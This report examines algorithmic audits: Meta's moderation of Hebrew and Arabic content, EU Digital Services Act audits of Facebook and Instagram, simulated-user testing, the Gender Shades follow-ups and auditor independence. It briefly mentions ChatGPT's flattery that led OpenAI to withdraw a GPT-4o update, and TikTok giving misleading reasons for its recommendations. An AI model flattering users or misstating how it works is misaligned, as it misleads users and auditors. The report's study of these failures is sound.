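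A year later, 12 civil society groups told Meta that its updates lacked evidence. In a letter that ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) reproduces, they acknowledged important improvements but called Meta's response insufficient. They asked for the accuracy, precision and recall of the Hebrew classifier. If the classifier flags 100 comments and 90 of them break the rules, its precision is 90 percent. If 150 comments break the rules in total, it has caught 90 of them, so its recall is 60 percent. Accuracy alone would show little about how well the classifier works, because one that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate if only one comment in 100 breaks the rules.

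*The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) analysed 3,520 complaints that users sent to the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh. Meta didn't answer nearly half of the group's 2,828 appeals. It reversed its decision in 926 cases, usually without a clear explanation. Complaints involving the Arabic word "shaheed" (martyr) fell after Meta relaxed its treatment of the word in July 2024. This is some evidence that changing the rule helped, although the study includes only 17 such complaints. Cristiano also calls the suppression intentional. Complaints that users chose to submit can reveal recurring errors, but they are weak evidence of motive. 7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026) calls for an independent human rights audit.

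A fix can also stop working after it is in place. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* refers to reports from June 2026 that Meta plans to replace 90 percent of its content moderation with AI. Sending posts to moderators who know the dialect would help little if most of those moderators were gone.

### A recommendation somebody can carry out

A usable recommendation states the finding, the factor behind it, the change that should address that factor, who is responsible, the deadline, and how success will be measured. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) describes a similar step in the car industry's failure mode and effects analysis, in which the team assigns responsibilities and deadlines, then confirms that each action worked.

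BSR's recommendation on Hebrew reads "Continue work on having functioning Hebrew classifiers." It doesn't define "functioning" or say where the classifiers should run, so Meta could call it complete before October 7 while leaving out Instagram comments. A stronger version might read:

> In May 2021, Meta left up too much Hebrew content that broke its rules, largely because it had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. By March 31, 2023, Meta's head of automated moderation shall have one working on all public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. Every three months, Hebrew speakers from outside that team shall check randomly chosen posts and comments on each platform until they have found 200 that contain hostile speech. Meta shall publish the classifier's precision and recall on these samples. This recommendation is complete when precision is at least 90 percent and recall at least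 70 percent on both platforms for two quarters in a row.

The targets are arbitrary, and Meta might reasonably negotiate them. The recommendation needs both, because Meta could raise recall by flagging more comments, including harmless ones. The checks would also take a lot of work. If one comment in 200 contains hostile speech, reviewers would have to read about 40,000 comments on each platform to find 200 hostile ones, enough to estimate recall to within about six percentage points.

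Companies may resist recommendations this specific, and an outside consultant may not know which manager should be responsible. Meta accepted 14 of BSR's recommendations in full or in part, and might have accepted fewer if each had come with a deadline and a pass mark. But the public would at least have learned from a refusal where Meta stood. The wrongful strikes from 2021 need a separate recommendation that Meta recheck the removals behind them and cancel each wrongful strike without waiting for the user to appeal.

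## Yearly audits of Facebook and Instagram under EU law

Meta was free to accept or refuse BSR's recommendations. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, it must assess the risks of Facebook and Instagram every year, hire an outside firm to audit both platforms, and reply publicly to the auditor's recommendations. In 2024 the accounting firm EY found Meta fully compliant with most of the obligations it judged. But EY gave no opinion on whether Meta had met its duties to assess and reduce risks to society, which the European Commission was already investigating. The Commission has since preliminarily found that Meta failed in those duties.

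### The yearly cycle

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, a company that runs one goes through five steps:

1. Under Article 34, the company assesses its systemic risks, which are risks to society such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections or public health. It must also do this before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
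2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.
3. Under Article 37, an outside auditor, which the company chooses and pays, checks whether it complied with these and the Act's other obligations.
4. The company has a month to reply to the auditor's recommendations. It can reject one, but it must explain why.
5. Under Article 42, it publishes its risk assessment, the audit report and its reply within three months of receiving the audit report. It can leave out confidential information.

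Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* has all three documents for both platforms.

The auditor can give one of three opinions on each obligation. "Positive" means that the company complied, "positive with comments" means that it complied but should improve something, and "negative" means that it did not comply. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe. The Commission's 2024 regulation on these audits requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use.

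Some obligations are much easier to meet than others. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the 2025 audits of 23 services. Auditors gave 87 percent of the services a positive opinion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but only 30 percent got one on reducing the risks.

The overall opinion tells readers less, because one negative opinion on any obligation makes the whole audit negative. Only 6 percent of the opinions on individual obligations were negative in 2025, yet 19 of the 23 services got a negative opinion overall. (KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, so its analysis partly covers its own work.)

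### What EY concluded about Meta

EY's first audit of Facebook and Instagram covered August 2023 to June 2024. Meta (2024) reported that it assigned more than 40 people to support the audit and that they spent over 20,000 hours on it. It also reported that over 90 percent of EY's conclusions showed full compliance.

That percentage covers the 54 sub-articles (numbered paragraphs of the Act) on which EY reached a conclusion. EY reached no conclusion on another 14 because the Commission was investigating compliance with them. If each of the five faults EY found concerned a different sub-article, EY confirmed full compliance with 49 of the 68 sub-articles, or 72 percent.

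EY labelled the five faults "except for", a phrase from financial auditing that isn't one of the Act's three opinions. Meta explains that EY wanted adjustments before Meta's measures would fully meet the requirement. That seems closer to a "negative" opinion than to "positive with comments", which is for companies that already comply.

One fault was that Facebook Dating didn't let users turn off recommendations based on their activity, which Meta fixed in February 2024. Another was that Meta's public Ad Library didn't explain why Meta had taken down certain ads, which it fixed in April. Meta made both changes months before the audit report came out, so EY's recommendations may have had little influence on them. None of the five faults concerned minors.

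The other three were still open when Meta published the report. EY wanted more detail in Meta's transparency reports, such as a breakdown of content moderation by type of violation, and Meta said it was working on this. A year later, KPMG found that missing categories and detail were still the main weakness in platforms' transparency reports. Auditors gave negative opinions to 22 percent of services on one of the main reporting obligations and 24 percent on another, down from 31 and 36 percent. These figures cover the whole industry, so they don't show whether Meta had fixed its own reports.

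EY stayed on for the 2025 audit. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) notes that only two of the first 19 services, X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress, changed auditors that year. According to KPMG, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because the Commission had so many investigations open. EY also reached no conclusion on 17 to 20 percent of each platform's individual obligations.

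### How EY tested three obligations

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares EY's 2024 reports on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube with KPMG's report on TikTok. The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical in method and conclusions, although the platforms differ.

The Act gives users the right to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like. On Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could choose between feeds at any time and that the option was easy to reach. On YouTube, EY also changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audited period.

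Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, later took up the same question about Meta. In May 2026 it announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026) that it would examine whether Meta uses "dark patterns", or manipulative designs, that may keep people from choosing a feed without profiling. Opening an investigation doesn't mean the regulator has found a violation, and Meta may have changed the design since EY looked at it. Still, checking that a setting exists can't show how many people find it or whether it changes what they see.

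The Act forbids ads based on profiling when the platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. EY judged this by the age the user had stated, so a 12-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult. Meta passed because it shows no ads to users it identifies as minors.

The Commission has been less willing to rely on stated ages. It published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and in April 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta wasn't doing enough to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* reports that Meta relies mainly on the age users give. The finding concerns obligations other than the rule on ads, but it casts doubt on the evidence EY accepted. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Meta's 2026 risk assessment describes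 the Commission's guidelines as "fully integrated".

The Act also forbids platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about a person's health or sexual orientation. EY noted that Meta's contracts made advertisers responsible for the data they used. But the Act makes Meta responsible for not showing these ads, and the contracts can't establish whether they appear.

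Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so EY may have run further tests that it described in confidential annexes.

### Why auditors withheld their opinions

EY belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advises auditors that in many cases they should give no opinion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. In 2024, auditors withheld their opinions on Articles 34 and 35 for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress.

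The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later disagrees with them. The stated reason isn't very convincing, since auditors always work from incomplete evidence and can say what they didn't see. Waiting for the Commission also takes a long time. It opened its investigation of Meta's scam ads in April 2024 and had not made a final decision by early December 2026.

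The consulting firm FTI ignored the group's advice when it audited X in 2024. It gave negative opinions on how X had assessed and reduced its risks. For example, X shows some borderline posts to fewer people instead of removing them. X had treated this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider the harm from leaving the posts up as well.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission's investigation was still open. It then hired BDO for the next audit, and BDO withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. The Act allows a company to change auditors, and some other EU rules require it to protect independence. But if platforms can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, auditors have a financial reason to be cautious.

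FTI has been just as firm with Pornhub. Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe alternatives and put adults' privacy at risk. The Commission had already made a preliminary finding against Pornhub and three other sites in March 2026 for admitting anyone who clicked to say they were over 18.

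Pornhub is an easier case than Instagram because no one under 18 should be on it. Even so, FTI showed that an auditor can reach a clear conclusion on a loosely worded duty while the Commission is pursuing the same question. Despite the rating, Pornhub again refused to introduce the checks.

### What the Commission concluded about Meta

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too hard for users to report illegal content and to appeal when Meta removed their posts. Meta promised to fix these problems, and on November 30, 2026, the Commission made those promises legally binding, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out.

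The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will remove messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. Users who appeal will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files.

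EY had probably given no opinion on these obligations in 2024. Meta didn't list the 14 sub-articles that EY left open, but reporting and appeals were part of the investigation the Commission had begun that April. The new commitments will be much easier to audit, because an auditor can check them by counting clicks. To learn whether Meta handles the reports any better, an auditor would need a sample of the reports and Meta's decisions on them.

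The Commission's other findings concern risk assessment, the area where auditors have had the most trouble. In July 2026, the Commission criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feeds (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Its investigation indicated that Meta had not adequately assessed how these features affect users' physical and mental health.

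The December finding is about scam ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, states that millions of these ads have produced billions of impressions in the EU. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not properly assess how severe or probable the harm was, and did not sufficiently examine scammers' usual tactics, such as AI-generated ads in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments.

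The announcement doesn't describe a proper assessment, but the arithmetic could be simple. Suppose one in 100,000 views of a scam ad leads somebody to pay, and the average loss is €2,000. A billion views would then produce 10,000 victims and €20 million in losses. Meta could estimate the number of views by checking a random sample of ads, and banks could help estimate the losses. Meta would also have to consider how often victims get their money back, since the UN Guiding Principles treat a harm as more severe when it is hard to repair. Repeating the estimate each year would show whether Meta's measures were working.

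EY gave no opinion on Meta's risk assessment in 2024. It probably gave none in 2025 either, since KPMG found that auditors could not reach a conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 for several social media platforms. EY could have found part of the problem by comparing two years' risk assessments to see what Meta had changed. But the Commission had some extra evidence, including complaints from regulators in Ireland, Austria and the Czech Republic.

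The Commission suggests that Meta verify who its advertisers are, exchange warnings with banks, train its reviewers better and make it easy for users to report large numbers of scam ads. Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, so the finding may change. If the Commission confirms the finding, it could fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

### Testing with simulated users

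Solarova and colleagues argue that even a willing auditor couldn't judge a recommender system with the methods EY and KPMG used. Both firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than company accounts. Under it, auditors inspect documents and systems, watch procedures, interview staff, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves.

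These methods suit processes such as payment approval, which will probably work the same way next month. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, and the platform often tests new versions of it, so an auditor who checks it in March may learn little about how it works in June. KPMG had this difficulty with TikTok.

The paper also cites evidence that platforms' own explanations can mislead auditors about how a system works. In earlier research, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

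Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also use simulated users, like the bots that The Wall Street Journal set to watch TikTok. To test whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, the auditors would create one group of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25. Both groups would have the same mix of genders, countries and interests, such as gaming or fitness. Each account would first watch videos about its interest, then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditors would count the ads that matched each account's interest. They would conclude that the platform was profiling minors unless it showed the minors' accounts significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts.

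That last step could lead the auditors to conclude wrongly that the platform was profiling minors. This would happen if the platform profiled nobody, because minors and adults would then see about the same share of ads matching their interests. It could also easily happen if the auditors used too few accounts, because small samples seldom show statistically significant differences.

A better test would compare minors with other minors. If gaming ads make up 40 percent of the ads that 16-year-old gaming fans see but only 10 percent of those that 16-year-old fitness fans see, the platform is probably using their interests to choose ads. But it might be matching ads to the video on the screen, which isn't profiling, so both groups should watch the same videos while the auditors count ads.

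On Facebook and Instagram, accounts with a stated age under 18 should see no ads, so this test would mostly confirm what EY found. Auditors could learn more from accounts with a stated adult age that are used the way a child would use them, since EY's test did not cover such users.

Solarova and colleagues haven't run their proposed test, so there is no evidence yet that it would catch something EY missed. They acknowledge that simulation is technically demanding, because each platform needs its own software and each question requires further adjustments. The simulated accounts follow scripts that real people wouldn't, and they cover only a small part of what users do. Solarova and colleagues also cite research showing that the results of such audits are hard to reproduce, which would be a serious problem if a fine depended on them.

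Simulated users can't show whether a company has trained its moderators or kept its records, either. Solarova and colleagues therefore want to add simulated users to the existing audits and keep document review. They have run such studies themselves, so they naturally see the method's promise, but the case for using both is strong. An auditor who has read Meta's rules on minors knows what to test, and simulated users can show whether the platform follows those rules.

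### When OpenAI's first audit is due

OpenAI will soon need an auditor too, because on August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which places it under the Act's strictest rules (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold for designation.

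The law firm Slaughter and May writes that OpenAI must comply with these rules by January 2027. The first platforms covered by the rules had a year from their compliance deadline to complete an audit, then three months to publish it. On the same timetable, OpenAI's auditor would finish by about January 2028, and OpenAI would publish the report by about April.

The audit may not cover everything ChatGPT does. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that the obligations apply to its search function, and that many questions will remain open until the Commission begins supervising it. An auditor could examine whether ChatGPT's search answers send people to scam websites, but the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update might be out of scope because it arose in ordinary conversation. However, Google included users' unhealthy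 relationships with chatbots in its 2026 risk assessments, so OpenAI may find it hard to leave the subject out.

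## Whether audits reduce harm

An audit can be accurate without changing anything, just as Meta's yearly risk assessments apparently left the risk from scam ads largely unchanged. Showing that an audit reduced harm requires measuring the system before and after the audit, and estimating what would have happened without it. The best-known attempt to do this examined software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph.

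### Testing the same companies twice

*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested gender classification software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. They ran the test in May 2017 on photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by sex and skin colour. They sent the companies their results privately that December and publicly named all three in February 2018.

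Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. They sorted people into four groups by sex and skin colour. The gap below is the difference in error rate between a company's best and worst groups, in percentage points:

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
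|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The three named companies had all released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about 190. Their error rates fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women and did not rise for lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced the updates.

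Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, which weakens the comparison with them. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points then, it would have narrowed by more than IBM's without any public audit. That seems unlikely, but Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that their study can't rule it out. They also chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because it was promoting its software to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. Kairos had therefore already faced some of the pressure from that audit.

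The size of the improvement also depends on how one counts errors. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, compared with 17 percent in the retest. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 percent. A customer who discards uncertain answers might see something like IBM's figure, but would get no answer for some faces. Buolamwini also worked on both the original audit and the retest, so she was partly measuring the success of her own audit.

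### Improvements that stayed close to the test

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. Auditors had already publicly criticised Microsoft's and Amazon's software, but no earlier audit had covered Clarifai's. When the software guessed people's sex, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. When it guessed their age, which the earlier audits hadn't tested, the gap was 11 points for Clarifai and about 29 for both Microsoft and Amazon.

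So the companies may have fixed only what auditors had publicly tested. Amazon's apparent fall from 31.4 points to 0.5 may partly reflect an easier test. The new test used photographs of 80 celebrities, and companies could have trained their software on pictures of the same people.

Later studies found that the problem persisted elsewhere. *Two-Face* (2021) cites several follow-up audits that still found disparities in commercial face recognition. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) examined an earlier step, detecting whether a photograph contains a face. It found disparities in commercial products about as large as those in academic models, which had received much less public criticism.

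Fewer errors in guessing sex from faces don't necessarily mean less harm. A wrongful arrest would come from software that matches faces to identities, which is a different task. Raji and colleagues argue that guessing sex can harm transgender people even when the software works as intended. They also describe how IBM, seeking more varied faces, built a dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

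In June 2020, after protests over racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to police. Campaigners and legislators had cited *Gender Shades* in letters and proposed laws. The audits probably contributed to these decisions, but it's hard to separate their effect from that of the protests.

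### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of audits in 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and in the work of journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultants and regulators. Only some of the audits had led to accountability.

Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup helped end an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich patients in cities. They also contributed to the settlement in which Facebook gave up Special Ad Audience for housing ads. Campaign groups often succeeded in court. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping an algorithm's cuts to support for people with developmental disabilities.

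The effects of consultants' audits were mostly unclear. HireVue commissioned ORCAA's audit of its hiring software and decided what the audit would cover. The company later said it would stop analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that audits have more effect when they name a target and make specific demands. They think this matters more than whether the auditor is an insider or when the audit takes place. Academics often made no demands, and only 14 percent of the abstracts of their product audits contained the word "accountability".

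The comparison is somewhat unfair to academics because it sets hundreds of ordinary papers against two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field. It also misses successes that companies never announce, and Verma and colleagues note that most audits are internal. In their one public example, Twitter stopped automatically cropping most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the software favoured white faces.

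The most complete evidence comes from the housing ads. Outside investigations supported a lawsuit, which led to numerical limits and a measurable fall in racial skew, but nobody has shown that more people found homes as a result.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) helps explain why this kind of evidence is scarce. It describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits. The code for one was no longer available, and the published instructions left out details such as how long a simulated user should watch each video. The original auditors had not released the list of videos TikTok recommended, so nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the videos on the platform. For example, if harmful recommendations fell from 10 to 5 percent after an audit, TikTok might have fixed something, or a dangerous trend might have passed.

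Solarova and colleagues suggest that differences between the EU's platform audits may reflect the auditors' methods more than the platforms' compliance. A platform could therefore fail one year and pass the next only because it hired a different auditor that measures something else.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor whom the company can replace has a financial reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks for a favourable report.

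Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a regulator removes this pressure. Their experiment covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

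1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
3. An independent agency made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported that a plant met the legal limit in 29 percent of readings. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than it cost to take the readings. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent, to about 6 percent of readings. The result held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the auditors' incentives mattered more than their character.

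Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from the regulator, accounted for most of the fall. This experiment provides much stronger evidence than the face-analysis studies because the researchers randomly assigned plants to the new system and measured the harm itself.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. The repeat visits could have had a large effect even though they covered only a fifth of the readings. If an auditor took one reading at each of ten plants, there was about an 89 percent chance that someone would recheck at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

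Pollution is also easier to audit than most AI risks. An agency can measure smoke again and compare it with the legal limit, and it could recalculate the selection rates of hiring software in much the same way. It would have more trouble checking an auditor's opinion on whether a company had properly assessed its risks to society.

The market for auditing advanced AI makes it even harder for auditors to be independent. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often doubt an auditor's independence once a single client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor paid equally by five AI developers would get 20 percent of its fees from each. Many of the people qualified to audit these companies also own shares in them.

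An auditor who takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. If the auditor's report is too embarrassing, the company might not let them test its next model. Company control over publication adds to this pressure. OpenAI, for instance, can ask its embedded assessors for redactions and delays.

Legal liability can make auditors more careful, but it can also deter them from taking on work. An auditor that carelessly passes a dangerous system should be liable. But a company might also sue over an honest report that lowers its share price, and the auditor is likely to be much smaller than the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an independent check.

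Even an independent auditor achieves little if the company can ignore a bad finding. Kun argues that accountability requires some sanction. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that helps ordinary users find harmful outputs from generative AI and report them to developers. The developers still decide whether to act, and some told the researchers that commercial goals often make this difficult.

### Audit washing

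Critics call it "audit washing" when an audit makes an inadequate system seem trustworthy. Suppose a hospital normally tests diagnostic software on its own patients before buying it. A vendor hires an auditor to check its software's accuracy on one easy set of scans, then advertises the product as "independently audited". The hospital skips its own trial and buys the software, which fails on its older scanners. Patients are less safe than they would have been without the audit, even though the audit report was accurate.

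Something like this seems to have happened with HireVue, which critics accused of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. A standard can cause the same problem if a weak audit can meet it. Jin and colleagues make this argument about DNA software, and employers can comply with New York City's hiring law even if their impact ratios are very low. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

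Defenders of narrow audits reply that these audits at least create a record that regulators can start from. Researchers could count the low ratios and missing data in New York's audits only because employers had published them. An audit can also force a company to measure something for the first time. An employer has to calculate an impact ratio before publishing it, and its managers then can't easily claim that they didn't know it.

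Even checks on a company's procedures can change behaviour. Raji and colleagues cite research from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their taxes after auditors examined how the companies prepared their accounts, not just the final documents. But most AI auditors, unlike tax authorities, can't punish companies.

These replies mostly depend on audits being published. If an audit stays confidential, outsiders cannot examine it, but the company can still advertise that it was audited. Publishing a weak audit lets competitors, journalists or regulators point out its limits, even if customers don't read about them.

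### What companies object to

Audits can take a lot of staff time. Meta's first audit under EU law took about 11 people's work for a year, which a start-up with ten employees could not spare. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of audits might lead some small companies to abandon products.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, particularly when one auditor works for several competitors. Giving auditors a copy of a model's weights is also a serious security concern, because somebody could steal that copy and run the model without the developer's safeguards.

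Working on the company's premises or in a secure computing environment reduces these risks but costs more. It doesn't help when a finding would be dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way to get a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon.

Companies can also reasonably ask to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues support this, as long as the company can't dictate the conclusions and the auditors keep a record of its objections.

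### Comparing the remedies

Auditors tend to favour accreditation as the remedy. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, points out that the state's law requires audits by a profession that doesn't yet exist. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House's AI accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. That is probably true, but firms that sell accredited AI assurance, as Desai's does, would also benefit from rules that keep out competitors.

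The Indian experiment gives a reason to doubt that accreditation is enough. Gujarat already required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Auditors still falsely reported almost three in ten readings as compliant. Accreditation can keep out unqualified auditors, but it does much less to stop qualified ones from auditing badly when they have a reason to.

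Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. They also suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, which would cost almost nothing, and cite evidence that signing improved results in financial auditing.

Assigning auditors has better evidence than the other remedies, at least when somebody also rechecks their work. The money to pay auditors could come from a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or insurers. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits because they pay when things go wrong, but they may care less about harms that their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these funding sources because there is little evidence on how they compare.

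Assigning auditors at random would be difficult for the most advanced AI systems because, by one estimate, only a few hundred people work full-time on external safety evaluation. A regulator could instead choose at random from a shortlist of qualified auditors.

Legal protection would help researchers who audit systems without being hired to. *Gender Shades* needed no invitation from the companies, but researchers who break a platform's terms of use can lose their accounts or be sued. *WeAudit* calls for a "safe harbor" for outside organisations, experts and ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues propose a version that would require researchers to disclose problems responsibly and avoid taking sensitive data. Companies could promise this protection without waiting for a law. It would leave researchers free to criticise but wouldn't give them access to internal documents.

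A public register would make it harder to hide bad results. Brundage and colleagues suggest one that shows each company's safety policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. The face-analysis studies give this idea some support, because the companies improved after the auditors publicly named them.

A mandatory follow-up audit is the most direct way to find out whether a company fixed the problem. The auditor should use new test data and add a related task that the company couldn't predict. Otherwise the company might fix how its software treats women with career breaks but leave the same problem for people returning from a long illness. A regulator would also need the power to penalise companies that don't improve.

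Follow-up could also provide the missing evidence on whether audits reduce harm. Suppose a regulator must audit 200 vendors of hiring software but can audit only 100 a year. It could choose the first 100 at random and collect selection rates for men and women from all 200 before the audits and a year later. If the gap between men and women narrowed more at the audited vendors, the audits would be the likely reason. The regulator would have starting figures for the unaudited vendors, which Raji and Buolamwini didn't have for Amazon and Kairos.
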